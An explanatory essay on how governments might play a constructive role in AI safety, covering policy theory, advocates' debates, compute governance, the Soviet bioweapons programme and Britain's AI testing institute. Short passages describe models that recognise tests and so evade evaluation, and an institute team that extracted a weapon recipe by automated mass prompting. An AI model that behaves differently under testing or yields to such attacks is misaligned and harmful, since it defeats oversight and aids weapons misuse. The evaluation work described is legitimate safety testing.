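# Whether governments can be induced to play a constructive role in AI safety

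## What a constructive role would be, and what makes governments act

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or people losing control of a system. Most of the work falls to the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known of these developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

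Governments have powers that no company or charity has. They can force a firm to hand over information, keep a product off the market, spend public money and make treaties. They can also ignore a danger, let the industry write its own rules, or pay for a race to build more powerful systems. A government plays a constructive role when its actions, on balance, lower the risk of severe harm from AI.

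That definition depends on effects rather than intentions, and it is hard to apply. Suppose a state opens a laboratory to test AI models and, out of the same worry, subsidises a crash programme to overtake a rival country. Only their combined effect matters, and it is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. A law that changes nothing does not meet the definition, and it may do some harm if it takes attention that a better law needed.

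The question has three parts: whether a state will act, whether its action will help, and whether outsiders can influence either. Perry and Uuk (2019) divided it in much the same way in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They imagined a law that sets up a surveillance system to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They asked whether a government could realistically carry it out, whether the law would still do its job after passing through the legislature and the ministries, and what advocates could do to improve the odds of both. People deciding where to put money or careers call the third part tractability, meaning how far a given amount of effort is likely to change what a government does.

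### Why private incentives leave a gap

Suppose a developer sells access to a model for a monthly fee, and a buyer uses it to break into a water company's control system, leaving a town without water for a week. Economists call the town's loss an externality, because the townspeople took no part in the sale and the price did not reflect their loss. A developer that considers only its profits will spend on safeguards only as long as they save it money, and will stop well before it has spent enough to protect the town.

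Developers have some private reasons to be careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from many countries, cites polling and research indicating that safety concerns have become a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI. But customers pay for the safety that benefits them directly. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI firms profit from speed and market share, while resilience benefits the public and no single firm can sell it. A firm that slows down loses out while everyone shares the benefit, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others.

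Uncertainty makes the waiting worse. Mengesha cites climate change experiments in which players pay into a common pot to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players do not know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Applying this to AI companies is an analogy, but a fair one, since nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes catastrophic.

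### What a state can do about it

The mildest step governments can take is to fund research. This could lower the risk that nobody knows how to test or control a powerful model when the need arises. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers who would receive such funding, concedes that better tools do little by themselves to improve governance and that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck.

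A state can also test models itself. Pre-deployment testing examines a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. It bears most directly on misuse, such as a novice seeking help with a biological weapon. In their review, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. They also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous capability.

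A duty to disclose could lower the risk that officials learn of a danger too late. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated crises in which governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share. It suggests that public funding and purchasing would give a state leverage to obtain more information. A state that buys AI can put conditions in the contract, though its leverage is limited by the contract's size. These conditions also lower the risks of the state's own use of AI, in hospitals or armies for example.

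Licensing goes further. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme in which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, offering access to it, or releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. American agencies already approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors this way. Licensing is meant to prevent the release of a model that is too dangerous. A ban on publishing certain research, modelled on American nuclear secrecy, would be meant to keep dangerous methods from terrorists and criminals. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license models, and the agency's procedures might be too slow for the technology. A court would presume a ban on publishing research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

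Rules short of a licence differ in how much they let firms decide. *The Policy Playbook*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes rules that prescribe a feature (cars must have airbags), rules that set a result (cars must reach a certain fuel efficiency) and rules that require a process (a factory must plan how to reduce its use of toxic material). Process rules suit a technology that officials understand poorly, but they rely on companies to make decisions against their own financial interest.

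Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. In the water company example, the price of the model would then have to reflect the town's loss. Perry and Uuk report legal scholar Matthew Scherer's argument that existing tort law already gives large, visible AI companies some reason to be careful. Liability should work best for common, moderate harms. It is weak against a catastrophe because no court can collect more than the firm owns.

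Last, states can negotiate with each other to address the risk of a race in which each country cuts corners because it expects the others to. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, is pessimistic about such negotiations. It argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that open its models to outsiders.

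A government that has these instruments will not necessarily use them for safety. *AI Policy Levers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ranked the existing tools that the American government was likely to use on AI for national security. Research spending came first, followed by restrictions on foreign investment and on exports. A government can use all of these to get ahead of a rival. CSET says that most governments try to promote innovation, obstruct adversaries and deploy AI safely at the same time.

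### Why states stay passive, and what moves them

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of passivity in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group will organise when each member has much at stake, but a large group whose members each have little at stake mostly will not, even if its total loss is greater. The textbook example is American limits on sugar imports, which keep the price of sugar up. The higher price is worth a great deal to a few thousand farms and costs each household a small sum a year, and few voters have ever written to Congress about it.

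Safety rules for AI likewise impose costs on a handful of developers and spread the benefits over everyone. The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to a count cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, more than 50 per cent above the level four years earlier. These figures do not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. Perry and Uuk doubted that the public would organise at all around the risks of advanced AI, because those risks seemed remote and abstract.

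Yet states do sometimes act against concentrated interests. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation based on three parallel streams in politics: the problems that compete for officials' attention, the proposals that specialists keep in circulation, and the political mood, including who holds office. A policy window is the short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making change possible. Bill Clinton made health care a priority of his 1992 campaign and took office with a window open, but his administration failed to pass its bill and the window closed.

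The idea of a policy window is popular, but people use it loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, relay the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without his definitions. Such loose use makes it easy to credit a window for any law that passed, but hard to judge beforehand whether one is open, or how wide. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought that AI safety advocates had misjudged the months after ChatGPT's release in this way.

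Disasters often open policy windows. Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's definition of a focusing event to one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, threatens a particular place or group, and reaches officials and the public at virtually the same time. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill meets all these criteria. Birkland writes in *After Disaster* that Congress had been stuck on oil-spill legislation for fourteen years before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to much less policy change, because its effects were intangible and supporters and opponents of nuclear power already held fixed positions.

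Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will have an effect. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) add in *During Disaster* that a single event is seldom enough, and that windows for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but rarely lead to a law. The paper also finds that even COVID-19 did not fit the definition of a focusing event, because it developed slowly and experts had expected it. Some harms from AI, such as a break-in by an AI system, are sudden, but a gradual loss of human control might never include a moment when everyone notices it.

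In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event that reveals a danger without being a catastrophe itself. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually adapted to a technology only after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation agency in response to the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher fear that with AI the response may come too late, so advocates hope that smaller shocks will prompt governments to act sooner. But governments can draw the wrong lesson from a shock. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol drew great attention to AI, especially in China, and Perry and Uuk call it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race.

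Once a state does act, the firms it regulates have a strong incentive to shape the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, pointed to American road haulage. From 1935 a federal commission decided who could carry freight by road between states. Established hauliers objected to new applicants, and the commission turned many of the applicants away, so the rules ended up protecting incumbents from competition. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that gets its facts, experts and drafts from the industry will tend to see matters as the industry does.

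Governments also face a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society could easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Oil companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, when some doctors objected but had little evidence about the effects of small doses over many years. When the evidence came, half a century later, car makers and refiners had built their engines and plants around lead, and the United States did not finish removing it from road fuel until 1996. Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

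### Routes of influence, and how to judge a case

A state can come to act by several routes, and outsiders have more influence over some than others. Experts can persuade officials. Lawmakers are short of time and follow a few people they trust, so persuasion can take few resources, but trust takes years to build. Warning shots can prompt action within a week after a decade of failed persuasion, and they favour people who have already drafted proposals. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on preparing for an AI crisis, gabsherm gives the example of an American cybersecurity commission that published more than eighty recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. This is weaker evidence for what outsiders can achieve, because, as gabsherm acknowledges, the proposals that won in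 this and similar cases came from within government.

Elections change who holds office and therefore which proposals are considered, and the next election can reverse the result. Industry may also ask for rules. A careful developer may want its careless rivals regulated too, a large one may want requirements that small ones cannot meet, and any of them may prefer one weak national rule to many strict local ones. These requests sound much alike, so only the content of the rule shows whether it is a case of regulatory capture. Other states can set an example or apply pressure. European rules have often spread because companies found it simpler to follow them everywhere, but Wilkinson and colleagues see no sign of this so far in AI.

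To judge a particular case, one has to know what moved the state, because a government that acted out of fear of a rival will want different things from one that feared an accident. One also has to know what the state can now see and do that it could not before. A new statute is weak evidence of this, since DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing bodies. Whether officials can examine a model before its release, and what happens if the developer refuses, is better evidence. Finally, one has to know what went wrong, including any harm the action itself did, since the definition of a constructive role requires weighing that harm against the benefit.

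According to the Chatham House account, reforms made in a crisis last when enough of the parties come to have an interest in keeping them and someone keeps building support after attention has moved elsewhere. A president can revoke an order signed by a predecessor. But durability is only desirable if the rule is good. Governments find it hard to drop procedures that no longer make sense, and a measure designed for one year's models may still bind officials when the danger has moved somewhere else.

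## The dispute over whether to seek government involvement

People who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously disagree about whether to seek help from governments. Some expect governments to regulate AI whatever advocates do, and would work only on improving the rules. Some think governments would make the danger worse. Others want governments to act eventually but fear they will act too early or too late.

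### Whether governments will act on their own

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised the assumption, in many stories about AI catastrophe, that the rest of society would pay no attention until it was too late. This would be plausible if a small team could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in a basement within weeks. But language models had improved in public over several years, and politicians had noticed. By late 2023 Congress had held a hearing, Britain had organised a summit and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order, although AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett thought the timing showed that governments were reacting to the models themselves rather than to lobbying by safety advocates. He expected the rules to get stricter as the models improved, and gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United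 States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

If Barnett is right, advocates gain much more by improving regulation than by demanding it. His example of what can go wrong is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to bypass digital locks on films or software, even for someone who infringed no copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research on encryption. Barnett feared that legislators would regulate AI with the same good intentions and poor grasp of the technology, so he preferred careful advice from experts to broad public campaigns.

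This works only if attention lasts long enough to lead to legislation. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (Whittlestone, 2025) describes how quickly that attention faded. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By early 2025, when the same series met in Paris, it was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, announced there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Matthew Barnett's forecast runs to 2035, so a period of low interest does not refute it. But advocates who stopped arguing for regulation in 2023 because they expected it anyway would have stopped just before governments lost interest.

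Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants advocates to keep making the case and meanwhile to offer governments measures they would want for other reasons. A government that cares about growth may pay for AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against a pathogen designed with AI. One that cares about national security may pay for experts who track what AI can do, or for preparations against a wave of cyberattacks on power stations. She would also draft stronger rules in advance, so that they are ready the next time there is a chance to pass them. She insists that the other benefits be real and not a pretext for safety measures.

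This approach is risky because the government keeps its own priorities. Officials who hire experts to track AI because they want economic growth or military strength can use what they learn to speed up AI development. Preparations to withstand a cyberattack are much harder to misuse, so they are safer to propose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) doubt that officials understand what they would be regulating. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that policymakers in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix things. The chief executive of Google, for example, called the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. A policy adviser told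 Yudkowsky and Soares in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Such officials may treat AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about overregulating it.

This is a good reply to Matthew Barnett, because if everyone shares his confidence, nobody does the work. But Yudkowsky and Soares think only a few drastic interventions have a real chance of averting catastrophe, so an official who understands half the problem is of little use to them. Such an official is more useful to someone who thinks the risk comes in degrees, because an inspector who cares only about cyberattacks will still find out whether a model can carry one out.

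### Whether their involvement would help

In 2024, Maxwell Tabarrok granted that AI companies might be putting the world at risk but still wanted governments to stay out. He argued that politicians answer to their own voters at the next election, while nearly all the harm of an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations. He therefore expected politicians to neglect the risk, as they neglect public debt and climate change. He also expected them to keep building military AI however they regulated the companies, and to use their new powers to protect well-organised interest groups.

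Tabarrok took some of his evidence from the 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok also pointed to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power and raced each other to build weapons. Even a very successful campaign can go wrong. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), but Tabarrok complained that the law now obstructs wind and solar farms while oil and gas get exemptions. He did not expect AI safety advocates to do much better.

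Tabarrok treats regulation of companies and military AI as if they must increase together, but a state can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI. Rules on companies might even slow military AI, because much of the basic science comes from commercial work. His environmental example is selective. The same movement also won the Clean Air Act of 1970, and NEPA's effect on wind farms is a poor basis for judging that law. His account of the hearing is harder to answer, because advocates who frighten politicians cannot control how they respond.

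Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was nervous in 2023 about most ways governments might get involved, though he thought they could play a crucial part later. He thought that nobody knew what the critical situations would look like, and that a government would be stuck with its early mistakes for longer than a company would. He also thought governments were too inclined to see AI as a race against other countries rather than as a danger to everyone. He advised governments to avoid premature action, including spending on more capable AI.

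He made exceptions for steps with little downside. A government could hire and train people who understand the worst risks. It could fund AI safety research through the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spend more than $10 billion a year. It could also get to know leading researchers before a crisis and help companies protect their models from theft. His top concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on AI in other countries, because a government that knew its rivals were far from building dangerous systems would have less reason to rush. This approach depends on governments still being able to act when they know more.

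Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2025 what governments would do if they came to believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He thinks they would want to control it and could do so without nationalising anything. A couple of officials could visit each company, explain that their superiors would like to follow its progress, and mention the laws on exporting military technology.

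Fewer organisations would then be building AGI, so fewer could lose control of it or use it to seize power. The United States and China might keep AGI from everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the few people in charge could use AGI to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove, and two hostile states might race each other more recklessly than companies do. Herd does not know which effect is larger, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AGI safe or how particular leaders would behave once they had it. He also distinguishes between telling a government that AGI is powerful and telling it that AGI is dangerous. A government that mainly grasps that AGI is powerful may decide to build it first and be careful when it gets close.

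Having fewer AI developers may not reduce the risk. If, for illustration, each of ten companies had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. A single rushed state project with a 20 per cent chance would be more dangerous than all ten companies combined. Government control reduces the risk only if the remaining project is careful enough to make up for its haste.

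### Whether the decision can wait

Karnofsky wanted governments to keep their options open. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that some of those options will disappear unless governments act to keep them. He asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to.

Under his plan, states would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track every new chip from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each state would let the others check that it was complying. The plan focuses on training because it is easy to detect. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it afterwards.

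Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that could defeat such a plan and rates how reversible each would be. One is that chips may spread too widely to trace, through smuggling, ordinary sales or stockpiles at military sites. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so tracking the chips would be manageable if governments started now. He thinks that governments would have difficulty finding the chips again once they had lost track of them.

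Progress in algorithms is worse, because nobody can take back a method once researchers know it. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. By simple division, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 after five years at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the fast one. At some point a group could train a dangerous model on equipment that no inspector would notice.

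The release of a dangerous model would be just as final. Thousands of people could download the weights, and they would probably need only a handful of chips to run them. Even if a developer never released a model and deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a foreign government. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

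Political developments could also end the opportunity to act. Society may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against restraint, and a war between the United States and China would end any talks. Peter Barnett, however, thinks company influence and a refusal to accept inspectors could both be reversed.

He thinks nobody would notice the last chance passing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments act early. They should track existing chips, he argues, and could require new ones to confirm their location to work. He also wants them to use export controls to keep chip manufacture in few places, fund research on devices that can tell training from ordinary use, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information with rivals, especially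 Washington with Beijing. None of this would halt AI development, and he says it would cost relatively little today.

The case for waiting is that early rules rest on guesses and tend to stay in place. That is a weak reason to delay counting chips, which only gets harder with time, or to delay reports on capabilities, which officials need to decide anything else. Karnofsky could accept both measures. It is a better reason to hesitate over chips that stop working unless they confirm their location, or over limits on direct sales to small buyers, which Peter Barnett also suggests. Buyers would find these measures burdensome, and a state with that much control over other people's computers could use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Export controls could also antagonise China, whose consent the plan needs.

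A larger gap is that none of his recommendations slows research on algorithms, although he rates the effects of that research as almost impossible to reverse. If the faster estimates are right, a perfect register of the world's chips would gain very little time. Since he says the point of no return is invisible, his reasoning favours early action in any year, and a government can't use it to decide how much to sacrifice for that action. He does show that waiting has drawbacks, which people who recommend patience often leave out.

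### Attention hazard and the Soviet biological weapons programme

To interest a government in a dangerous technology, advocates have to explain how powerful it is, and the government may then decide that it wants the technology for itself. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this problem an attention hazard, which exists when merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

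Staying silent about a risk can also do harm. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) applied the idea to machine learning, using the example of voice cloning. If researchers avoid talking to journalists about criminal uses, fewer criminals will think of them, but there will also be less pressure to build safeguards. The same trade-off arose in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found that language models could help people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level. It acknowledged the attention hazard but reported the finding, without operational details, because concealment would have held back the development of governance and access controls. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to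 good ones. An advocate who followed this rule would tell a defence ministry that a model had escaped its operators' control before mentioning that it was good at breaking into foreign networks.

The Soviet biological weapons programme looks like an example of attention hazard. The United States gave up its own programme in November 1969, and in April 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The Soviet Union went on to run by far the largest programme in the world, with 40 to 50 facilities, and denied that it existed. If the West's public stand against these weapons persuaded Moscow of their value, people who campaign about AI should worry about having the same effect.

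The signing of the convention cannot have caused the Soviet expansion, because the decision to expand came first. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme back to 1928 and dates the decision to rebuild it around genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Britain had proposed the treaty earlier, so the negotiations might have played some part, but neither historian lists them as a cause.

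The new idea reached the Soviet leadership through Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov, who had many contacts in the West, foresaw genetic engineering and wanted the country to catch up. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 and modelled his memorandum on one that had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably warned that the Pentagon would turn the new methods into weapons. Zilinskas also repeats a remark, possibly apocryphal, in which Ovchinnikov says the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

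American publications helped the Soviet programme, which had learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime effort who emphasised spreading pathogens through the air. Leitenberg adds that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read it that way. He also attaches some importance to an article on American genetic weapons that two retired Soviet generals published in 1977, but it appeared years too late to influence the decision.

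Soviet officials also did not believe that the Americans had stopped. The health minister toured a former American weapons site in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB told scientists in the weapons laboratories that the American programme continued. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US army had themselves used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme was still running. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that this deception had not affected the Soviet decision. The treaty could not settle doubts about whether programmes had ended, because the two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from the British draft.

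The evidence for all of this is thin, because the documents from the time remain secret and the scientists who later talked did not have the clearance to know why the leadership decided as it did. Zilinskas names six factors in the decision, including the existing programme, generous military budgets, a habit of copying Western technology and a good chance of keeping the work secret. The Soviet military already knew from forty years of work on germ weapons that they were possible, but it learned from abroad that there was a new way to make them.

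Meanwhile the West paid too little attention to biological weapons. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, describes how Western governments transferred their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States renounced the weapons and a treaty banned them. Even after anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons nebulous. The West learned how large the Soviet programme was only when insiders began to defect in 1989.

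The case supports a fairly narrow lesson for people who lobby on AI, which is that telling a ministry that China is ahead is riskier than telling it that nobody can reliably control these systems. On Zilinskas's account, the Soviet military acted because of the claim that a rival was about to have the weapon. The case also makes Karnofsky's top suggestion look less safe, because Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American strength, and decision-makers had little means of contradicting them.

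The Soviet case cannot show how much harm further warnings about AI would do. Genetic engineering was new and obscure in 1970, while AI companies advertise what their models can do and governments already spend heavily to get ahead of their rivals, so warnings can add less to the race. They could still intensify it, because many officials do not yet believe in AGI and might start racing for it if they did. The Soviet case is also weak evidence about terrorists, who may not have thought of a weapon until someone mentions it.

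### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreements. The numbers here are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Suppose that a state which gets involved helps with probability q, in which case it does an amount of good B. Otherwise it does an amount of harm H. Count staying out as zero. The expected value of involvement is then

qB − (1 − q)H

which is positive when q is greater than H/(B + H). If B is 3 and H is 1, involvement pays as long as the state has more than a 25 per cent chance of helping. If B is 1 and H is 3, it needs more than 75 per cent. Two people who both put q at a half would disagree about whether to invite the state in, and both would be reasoning correctly.

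If the state will act anyway, an expected value of zero is no longer an option, and advocates can only improve the odds. Raising q by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × (B + H), which is 0.4 in both examples. In the first, starting from a q of 0.5, the expected value rises from 1 to 1.4. In the second, it rises from −1 to −0.6. People who opposed inviting the state in therefore have as much reason to improve what it does as people who welcomed it.

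That formula captures Matthew Barnett's position. He thinks the state will get involved, so he tries to raise q. Whittlestone doesn't think the state's interest is reliable, and so has to work on both whether it acts and how. Tabarrok thinks q is low and H is large, and he would add that advocates can do little to raise q because politicians will use their proposals for other ends. In 2023, Karnofsky also thought q was low, but he expected it to rise as knowledge improved, and he looked for measures with a small H. A measure with a B of 0.5 and an H of 0.1 needs a q of only about 17 per cent to break even.

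Herd thinks B and H are both enormous and does not claim to know q. He therefore cannot say whether involvement is good, but he considers even a slight improvement in q very valuable. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the dispute is mostly about B. They think ordinary regulation that leaves companies free to build superintelligence has a B close to zero, which puts the break-even point close to 100 per cent however competent the officials are. Attention hazard adds to H.

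Peter Barnett's argument is about how B changes over time. In the first example, B is 3, H is 1 and q is a half, so acting now is worth 1. Suppose five years of study would raise q to 0.7. If B stays at 3, acting later is worth 1.8 and the state should wait. If chips and algorithms have spread so far that B has fallen to 1, acting later is worth only 0.4. Waiting is better as long as B stays above roughly 1.9. Karnofsky and Peter Barnett could therefore agree on how badly governments understand AI today and how fast they will learn, and still give opposite advice.

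## The United Kingdom: a state testing institute without a law

In November 2023 the British government founded an institute to test frontier models for severe risks. Three years later it was the best-funded body of its kind in the world, but no British law required developers to let it test their models. Karnofsky had advised governments to begin with steps that have little downside, such as hiring people who understand the worst risks, and Britain is an example of how far a state can get with such steps.

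### How the institute began

In March 2023 ministers published a White Paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and left oversight to existing regulators. The same month the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of other people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

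Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street that spring. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, Sunak remembers them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He said that the pace surprised even them.

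The government had already promised £100 million for a team to work on the technology, and soon named the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early, became its head and sold his stake in the company. In November Sunak gathered world leaders at Bletchley Park and announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, or AISI.

British policy had changed direction in about eight months without an election or a disaster. Viscount Camrose, an AI minister at the time, conceded in committee evidence published by UK Parliament that the tone of the White Paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit. In evidence also published by UK Parliament, Matt Clifford, an investor who helped Sunak organise the summit,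 told MPs that the change came about because consumers and businesses could already use very powerful systems such as ChatGPT, and the technology had reached an inflection point.

Clifford's explanation fits Matthew Barnett's view that governments react to the models themselves. But every rich country had ChatGPT in 2023, and none of the others came close to Britain's spending on testing. The models and the warnings explain why politicians paid attention, but Britain built a testing institute because its prime minister wanted one and a few people around him knew whom to hire. This is encouraging evidence for tractability, although it also means that a different prime minister might have done nothing.

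The founders were close to the industry. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak sought official clearance in 2025 for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Clifford also took a senior role there while he remained chair of ARIA, the state's agency for funding ambitious research, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what conflict-of-interest assessment it had made. These appointments show that the state and the companies drew on the same small group of people, which adds to the risk of regulatory capture, though they do not show that anyone bent the institute's work in Anthropic's favour.

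### What its staff test and who sees the results

Developers give AISI early access to their models by voluntary agreement. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and the AI companies themselves. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far higher pay in industry. They test whether models can help someone make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people, and they study whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

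Press accounts of the institute's funding differ. The Star reports a total of £360 million and about 100 employees. A Bloomberg column in Mint reports £240 million from the government in 2025, an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, the American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget.

Much of the work is attacking a model's safeguards. The Star describes four experts asking a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the developer, and Xander Davies, who leads the team, says the companies try to fix the problem and report back.

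Other tests measure what a model can do when it cooperates. In the spring of 2026 AISI gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours to complete it, and the models could finish much faster. The number of steps matters because a model may answer single questions about hacking very well and still fail at a long operation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model cannot retry a failed step. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete all 32 steps in about 19 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent it will complete them in about 72 per cent. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a test of single steps would barely show the change.

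How far this result applies to a real company depends on how closely the simulated network resembles a defended one. The trend over many tests is more informative than a single result. AISI first found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at under five months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the old rate and grow more than fivefold at the new one. A government can use that figure to decide how soon to repair its own computers, without having to take a company's word for it.

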